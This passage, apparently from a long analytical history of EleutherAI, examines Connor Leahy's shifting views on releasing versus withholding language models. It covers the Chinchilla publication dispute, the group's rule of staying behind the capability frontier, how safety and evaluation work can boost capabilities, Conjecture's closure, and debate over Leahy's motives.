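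Hiding only the method does not solve this. Leahy himself thought that nearly all the harm from GPT-3 was done once people knew such a model was possible. If so, a group that demonstrates a result but keeps the details private has already revealed the most dangerous part, because the result impresses people by showing them what is possible.

### The dispute over Chinchilla

Leahy gave DeepMind as an example of what he wanted to avoid. He had heard that its safety teams wanted to keep the Chinchilla result private, and that capabilities researchers pushed back because they wanted to publish it. DeepMind published the result in March 2022. Leahy's account is weak evidence, since it was secondhand and he named no sources.

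DeepMind found that developers should train models on roughly 20 tokens of text for each parameter. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter, and Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion, or 20 per parameter. By its own token count, EleutherAI had already reached the same ratio with GPT-NeoX-20B, "completely by happenstance".

The Chinchilla rule is close to the ideal case for secrecy. DeepMind had to train hundreds of models to find it, but anyone who reads the paper can apply it without repeating that work, and it helps every developer who trains a language model. Other companies would probably have found it eventually, since they were spending more and more on training and had strong reason to look for savings. But even a year's delay would have been far longer than any delay EleutherAI can have achieved by keeping quiet about chain-of-thought prompting.

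But DeepMind would have had to hide the model as well as the paper. If it had announced only that a model with 70 billion parameters was beating one with 530 billion, competitors would have known to look for something other than size. With both hidden, the researchers would have had nothing to show for their work.

Leahy wanted safety researchers at Conjecture to be able to call a result scary without risking their jobs or promotions. He said that they should lose "zero social capital" over a concern for secrecy. That is easier to arrange in a small company whose founders all worry about AI than in a large laboratory where many people build their careers on publications. This protection depends more on who runs the company than on how the rules are worded, so DeepMind could not have achieved it just by copying the rules.

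### Staying behind the frontier

EleutherAI's main safeguard was to build only what others already had. Leahy said it had never released a model or technique that would advance the frontier, and the promise not to release a far larger model was an extreme case of the same rule. Outsiders can check whether a model follows this rule by comparing it with existing ones, whereas they have to take a company's word for what it keeps secret.

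Outsiders who follow the rule also lose surprisingly little credit, because copying an existing system shows much of the same skill as building it first. GPT-NeoX-20B was about a ninth the size of GPT-3 and impressed people anyway, because they could download it. EleutherAI's Pythia models were even further behind the leading models, and they improved its reputation among safety researchers.

However, a model can be well behind the frontier and still contain a design idea that is ahead, like the arrangement of layers that Google took from GPT-J for PaLM. Comparing models also could not have flagged releases that weren't models, such as CarperAI's trlX software or the Pile, a collection of datasets, half of which Microsoft and Nvidia used. EleutherAI's claim not to have released capabilities that advanced the frontier is therefore roughly true of its models but doubtful for the rest of its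 work.

The rule also does not cover people who take their skills elsewhere. EleutherAI said it was hard to keep volunteers when it was teaching them skills "that pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per year" and asking them to work for free. Some took those skills to companies, including Wang, who went to OpenAI. Others started groups with different views. Leahy said in 2022 that he strongly disagreed with some of EleutherAI's offshoots, which believed in releasing things by default.

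EleutherAI later said it would take on a project only if it believed the work would not lead to a net increase in existential risk, and that it would check this even for projects meant to help alignment. The new test covers datasets and tools, which the older rule missed. But outsiders can no longer check whether a project passes, and the people judging a project are also the people who want to do it. Outside reviewers like Conjecture's would have helped. A few sceptical readers could have looked over the Pile in an afternoon and asked who was most likely to train on it.

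### Earning a name through safety research

An outsider can also choose work that adds little capability. Branwen's essays needed no models, though their argument was still about how to make AI more capable. Interpretability is a better choice. EleutherAI found that machine learning researchers could pick it up especially easily, and these researchers can admire a good method without accepting that AI might kill everyone.

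Nostalgebraist is the clearest example, having become known for the logit lens without an institution or a large model. In early 2022 nostalgebraist worked with Ostrovsky and Biderman on the first version of the tuned lens, which Belrose later took up. This work earned nostalgebraist standing among people who study language models, a much narrower audience than the investors and laboratory heads who listened to Leahy. It also did almost nothing to accelerate AI development.

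Researchers can also work on safeguards for open-weight models, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their 2025 experiment with filtered training data. The project required some of the same skills as the model-building that the Long-Term Future Fund had declined to pay for, but it gave competitors very little they could use beyond a way to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model.

EleutherAI came to the project with five years of public work behind it, including the Pythia design that the team reused, so the case does not show that a complete beginner could start with such a project. Good safeguards might also speed up the spread of AI, because developers who can remove the most dangerous knowledge from a model have one less reason to keep its weights private.

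Safety research sometimes feeds directly into capabilities too, even if the researchers don't intend it. In 2022 researchers at Stanford designed an alternative to the transformer with the help of tests based on "induction heads", a mechanism for copying patterns that Anthropic's interpretability team had described less than a year earlier. Transformers stayed dominant, so the effect on the frontier was probably small.

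Evaluation has a more basic version of this problem, because a good test has to get the best performance out of a model. Reynolds and McDonell argued that researchers were underestimating GPT-3 because they prompted it badly. On French-to-English translation, they took one of the smaller GPT-3 models and replaced OpenAI's wording with just the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon. The score rose from 18.7 to 33.3 on a standard measure, higher than the 27.9 it got from OpenAI's format with ten worked examples. They measured the model more accurately, but also showed everyone how to get better translations from it. An evaluator can publish the score and keep the prompt private, but other researchers can't verify the score without the prompt.

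## What the participants said afterwards

Leahy started by giving language models away, then ran a company that kept its results private, and now campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. He may regret how he began, but people also change jobs because the money runs out or because they think the old work is done, and Leahy does not seem to have said that EleutherAI's releases were wrong. What he and the others said about their own work is better evidence of their views than their later jobs are.

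| Date | Speaker | Statement | Kind of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Leahy | He will withhold his copy of GPT-2 as a sign of good faith | Changed policy |
| 2022 | Leahy | Releasing GPT-J may have been a mistake, but he thinks it was not | Doubt without regret |
| 2022 | Leahy | Conjecture will keep results private until someone clears them | Changed policy |
| Late 2022 | EleutherAI | Researchers no longer depend on it for large models | Continued defence |
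| Late 2022 | Belrose | She strongly disagrees that open models are bad for the world | Continued defence |
| 2023 | EleutherAI | It will avoid projects that raise existential risk on net | Changed policy |
| August 2026 | Leahy | Building a model did not enable him to understand it | Doubt without regret |

Nobody in the table plainly regrets a release, and Branwen does not seem to have judged his own essay either way.

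### Leahy's doubts about GPT-J

In his 2022 interview with Trazzi, Leahy said twice that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, but then said he did not think it was. He said he was not "ideologically committed" to having been right, and he thought people who disagreed with him were wrong but not crazy.

He gave two main reasons for standing by the release. The first was that Bau's group had used GPT-J and Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, had used the GPT-Neo models. The second was that building models had taught EleutherAI's members things that helped him set up Conjecture, though this supports only training a model, not releasing it.

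Leahy's later views weakened the first reason too. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, he argued that interpretability faced serious barriers to making very advanced AI safe, and that by default interpretability would probably be dangerous on balance. If so, the research he had cited in GPT-J's defence was less useful than he had thought, and some of it might even count against the release. He does not seem to have said so publicly.

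Leahy objected when an online post described Conjecture as a break with EleutherAI's beliefs. He replied that it was "not a deep shift in my beliefs about open sourcing". He wrote that EleutherAI, under him, had favoured releasing particular things for particular reasons and had never pushed the frontier. The post's author removed the phrase.

Leahy was right about EleutherAI's stated position, since the group had said in 2021 that some models would be too risky to release. His practice changed a great deal, but so did the work. EleutherAI had mostly copied existing systems, while Conjecture expected to discover new methods. Someone whose beliefs never changed could reasonably have been open about the first kind of work and secretive about the second.

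By June 2023, however, Leahy was warning about widely available models. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), the host asked why people could not just turn off a dangerous AI. He answered that hobbyists around the world were already running open-source systems on their own machines, so "there will be no shut-off button".

Leahy also recalled that, years before ChatGPT, someone announced in "our Discord server" that he had connected an open-source language model to his computer's command line. The man said it was trying to install software. Leahy found this funny but also wondered what the man thought he was doing. Leahy didn't name the server or the model, though EleutherAI's are the most likely ones.

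By 2023 the joke was much less funny. AutoGPT, a program popular that spring, repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for the next step toward a goal and carried out the answers. Leahy said he had worried about systems like this for years and had mostly avoided talking about them. He now expected something of the kind to end the world. But OpenAI had kept GPT-4's weights private, and GPT-J was far too weak to do much with a command line. His fear was therefore only a weak reason to regret releasing GPT-J, though it was a reason to be careful with the next open model.

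He made much the same distinction in the policies he supported. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. EleutherAI had never built a model close to that powerful, so he could sign without giving up his defence of GPT-J.

### The end of Conjecture

Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was ending. The company had raised about $10 million from venture capitalists. It began with interpretability and later moved to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems from limited, human-like reasoning steps that a user could check. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a summary of his public statements, reports that the company turned to a different product in 2025 because of funding limits and commercial competition.

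Leahy also blamed money in *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* ("AI researcher sounds the alarm"), an interview with the German channel Everlast AI. He said billions go to the big companies and almost nothing to safety research. (The transcript site dates the interview to October 2025, but Leahy speaks of having already closed Conjecture, so 2026 is more likely.) He recalled that when he sold AI products, customers only ever asked how many workers they could fire. In 2022 he had hoped rather boring business software would pay for alignment research.

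The closure is no evidence that he regretted EleutherAI, but it helps show how useful EleutherAI's reputation was to him. That reputation attracted investors and good job applicants to the company, which lasted four years, but not enough money to keep the research going once the products disappointed.

Conjecture's secrecy may have made this harder. A researcher who considered Leahy a colleague wrote that only a few of the company's public posts had been as good and original as expected. The researcher thought the restrictive rules on information might be one reason, but that the usual troubles of a start-up or the difficulty of the subject might also explain it.

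In the German interview, Leahy also said he had quickly realised that his early collaborators in open source "weren't fundamentally interested in whether it was safe", and that this was why he left to start a company.

In 2022 he had instead said that he left because the volunteers neglected dull work, and that he loved the people. Both explanations could be true. But if most of his collaborators did not care about safety, EleutherAI was much less persuasive than he had claimed, and persuasion was the main benefit he claimed for it.

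The later version may also be a simplification. Leahy was summarizing seven years in about a minute for a general audience, and by "open source" he may have meant the offshoots that believed in releasing things by default, which he already disagreed with in 2022. The English transcript is also an unreliable translation. In the opening clip, Leahy says he learned "that it's possible", but in the full interview the same sentence ends with "impossible". Its exact wording is therefore a poor basis for judging EleutherAI.

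### What he says now

His clearest statement about what he gained from building models came in August 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. He said that when GPT-2 appeared, his first instinct was that building such a system himself might help him understand it. He built one but "was not able to understand it".

This is very different from what he told Trazzi in 2022, when he credited building with most of his knowledge and stressed how much structure neural networks contain. In the German interview he said that researchers know almost nothing about what happens inside AI systems. He compared the researchers to neuroscientists who can perhaps tell that a person is trying to move an arm but cannot read the person's thoughts.

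The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a network can be full of structure that nobody can read yet. Building a model can also teach someone how to train it without teaching them how it works internally. But Leahy's emphasis has reversed, and each version suited what he was doing at the time. In 2022 he was recruiting people to study the insides of models, and by 2026 he was asking governments to ban superintelligence, arguing in part that nobody understands those insides.

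He told Democracy Now! that creating a superintelligence should be a crime, like building a nuclear bomb. His employer, ControlAI, says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials in support of a ban. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on new American data centres because it would not directly address the danger. They want to prohibit superintelligence itself.

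On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI and renewed his call to pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban. Leahy welcomed the bill as the first of its kind in America. It would not cover models like GPT-J, so Leahy can campaign for it without conceding anything about that model's release in 2021.

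Leahy's copy of GPT-2 still helps him get a hearing. Amy Goodman, the host of Democracy Now!, began by asking about it because it was "so intriguing". The German interviewer told viewers that Leahy came from AI research himself as well as warning about AI, and cited the copy as proof. Neither introduction mentioned that it was far worse than the original. Trazzi had met an OpenAI employee in 2022 who remembered the project mostly for its careless testing. The copy now seems to impress general audiences more than it impressed specialists, which helps Leahy because he now addresses lawmakers and the public.

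There are other ways to get attention. The host of Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy* invited Leahy after seeing an Instagram clip in which he said that none of his friends had children. The clip came from a conference in Amsterdam that had asked him to talk about AI. Leahy told the host that the other speakers had spent over an hour on politics before he spoke, and that his remark about children changed the whole conversation.

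### The people who stayed

EleutherAI's remaining leaders thought the releases had served their purpose. At the end of 2022, the group wrote that it had trained large models because researchers needed hands-on access to technology like GPT-3. Now that others were releasing bigger models, it felt "like the torch had been passed". The group said it was free to do the research it had wanted the models for, and that this had always been the plan.

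In a 2023 post on its alignment work, EleutherAI said it had at first focused mainly on supporting open-source research rather than on alignment, although many core members thought alignment was important. In 2021, however, the group had said that safety research had always been a primary motivation. Its members had joined for different reasons, so each account may be accurate for some of them. But anyone who defends EleutherAI by pointing to its original safety plan has to explain why the group later described that plan as secondary.

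How much credit EleutherAI can claim depends on whether other organisations would have released large models by the end of 2022 anyway. If they would have, it can take credit only for the months it saved researchers. If its example persuaded them, it deserves more credit but also shares responsibility for what people did with those organisations' models.

Belrose, who arrived after the big models, defended openness most directly. In a comment for the same history, she wrote that too many people concerned with alignment think open models are bad for the world, because they bring human-level AI closer or put it into the wrong hands. She said she understood that view but strongly disagreed. She also said she could not have done much of her research without EleutherAI's computers and volunteers. That is good evidence that an open group helped her, but it doesn't show whether the releases sped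 up anyone else.

Other members were also positive. Brown, the engineer who had moved into AI through the group's models, called himself a big believer in open models. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, wrote more drily that EleutherAI's main virtue was "to be wrong in interesting and useful ways". EleutherAI had asked for these comments for the end of a history it wrote about itself, so they were unlikely to include people who had left unhappy.

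Under the test in the 2023 post, a project should not increase existential risk on net, the people involved should be enthusiastic, and EleutherAI should be better placed to do it than anyone else, or others should be neglecting it. This last condition is a large change from 2021, when EleutherAI defended its plan to copy GPT-3 partly by saying that others would build such models anyway. A group that picks neglected projects is choosing work that will not happen without it, so it has to be more careful about harm. EleutherAI did not say whether the Pile or GPT-J would have passed the test.

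Most of EleutherAI's releases since then have been far from the frontier. Besides Pythia, it built Korean language models when almost every model with more than a billion parameters was English, Chinese or multilingual. In October 2023 it and several universities released Llemma, two open mathematics models with 7 and 34 billion parameters. In 2025 it helped train two 7-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile to show that openly licensed text was good enough to train on.

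Llemma still contributed to AI capabilities, because it gave other developers a better starting point for mathematical AI. It is also the sort of tool that a dozen academics had thanked Biderman for working on. Whether it raised risk on net depends on how one weighs those two things, and EleutherAI does not seem to have published its own reasoning.

The other founders' careers are hard to interpret. Gao left for OpenAI and Black for Conjecture, though Gao kept taking part in alignment discussions on EleutherAI's server. Someone who regretted the releases might take an alignment job, but so would someone who had wanted one from the beginning. Gao and Wang both joined OpenAI, whose private model EleutherAI had set out to copy, so they evidently did not object to closed models strongly enough to stay away. The image-generation researchers who went to Stability AI could keep releasing their work.

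### The argument over motives

Some readers doubted that Leahy's explanations were worth much. When Trazzi posted highlights of the 2022 interview on LessWrong, one reader offered an unflattering version of Leahy's career. In it, an ambitious man with a talent for machine learning wants to raise his status, and the only way he can think of is to publish models that many people will use. This would bring dangerous AI closer, so he looks for an argument that makes it acceptable. He decides to build a successful capabilities group first and use his fame to promote alignment afterwards. Later he again wonders how to raise his status, and starts a venture-funded company.

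The reader said that everything Leahy had done was compatible with this story, but conceded that EleutherAI might have done more good than harm. The reader soon retracted the comment but left it up with a line through it. The reader had decided that the comment, even if literally true, attacked someone who was basically doing something good.

Another reader had called the comment "Kremlinology of the heart". The reader complained that people who try to help get their motives picked apart while openly selfish people are left alone, and gave this as a reason for never bothering with altruism. Someone else did not care what drove Leahy as long as it made him work harder on alignment.

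But several readers thought it would be a mistake to drop the subject. One argued for examining how people make decisions when they take large risks more or less on their own, or have a lot of influence that outsiders cannot easily check. To that reader, the head of an alignment company with strict secrecy and unusual personal control seemed to meet both conditions. Another added serious conflicts of interest as a reason for scrutiny. Trazzi replied that Leahy and his co-founders had not acted alone, because they had talked to other people in the field before starting Conjecture.

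The original story is weak because it would fit almost anything Leahy did. If he had given up machine learning to write about AI risk, someone could have called that a bid for status too. A reader offered a more useful version, pointing out that ambitious people tend to believe in plans that suit their talents. Leahy was good at building models, and his plan for reducing the danger began with building them. That might, by luck, have been the best plan, but the best plan might also have been one that didn't use his talent.

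This version is easier to test, because if it is true, he should rarely have given up anything impressive for safety. He decided not to release his GPT-2 copy in 2019, though by then he knew how weak it was. He says EleutherAI kept two discoveries secret, but there is little evidence of how much it gave up by doing so. Putting Conjecture's research behind strict rules was a greater sacrifice. This doesn't prove he had no self-interest, but a man who cared only about status would probably have published more.

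Reputation also affects how far the later statements can be trusted. EleutherAI relies on volunteers and supporters who believe in open research, so it had good reason to describe its releases as a success. Leahy's position in 2026 is more unusual, because admitting a mistake might improve his reputation. Audiences like converts, and the German interviewer gave him a chance to present himself as one by asking what had made him almost switch sides. Leahy answered that he had worried about controlling such a powerful AI since he was about 19 or 20. He didn't claim to have repented, but his answer still reflects well on him because it presents him as having been right all along.

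Admissions that go against the speaker's interest deserve more trust. EleutherAI gained nothing by reporting that nobody had seriously asked for its GPT-NeoX-20B checkpoints, and Leahy did not need to say that GPT-J might have been a mistake. But even honest participants can only report what they knew and why they acted. In 2020 nobody at EleutherAI could know that DeepMind was preparing a model larger than GPT-3, so honesty would not have helped them estimate how much difference their work was making.

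### Whether they could have stopped

Trazzi defended the founders by saying that once the project had grown, it was too late to call it off. A reader replied that such momentum is itself dangerous. EleutherAI's history contains a small example of this.

When EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, it promised to release the weights a week later. The group normally avoided deadlines and set this one to motivate itself. "And so we were stuck with it," EleutherAI wrote afterwards, whether the model was ready or not. Members spent the week rushing to write up and test the model. A public promise like this helps volunteers finish, but it also makes late objections embarrassing to raise. Leahy had handled this better in 2019, when he left himself a way to cancel the release of his GPT-2 copy.

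Within months of the release, several of EleutherAI's leaders had left, and the remaining active members were working mainly on other organisations' projects. More people drifted away because they wanted to be where the activity was, and those who stayed sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Biderman spent the summer working out how to revive it. The founders could therefore have ended the model-building at almost any time by no longer organising it, but they could not have recalled the Pile or GPT-J, which other people had already downloaded.
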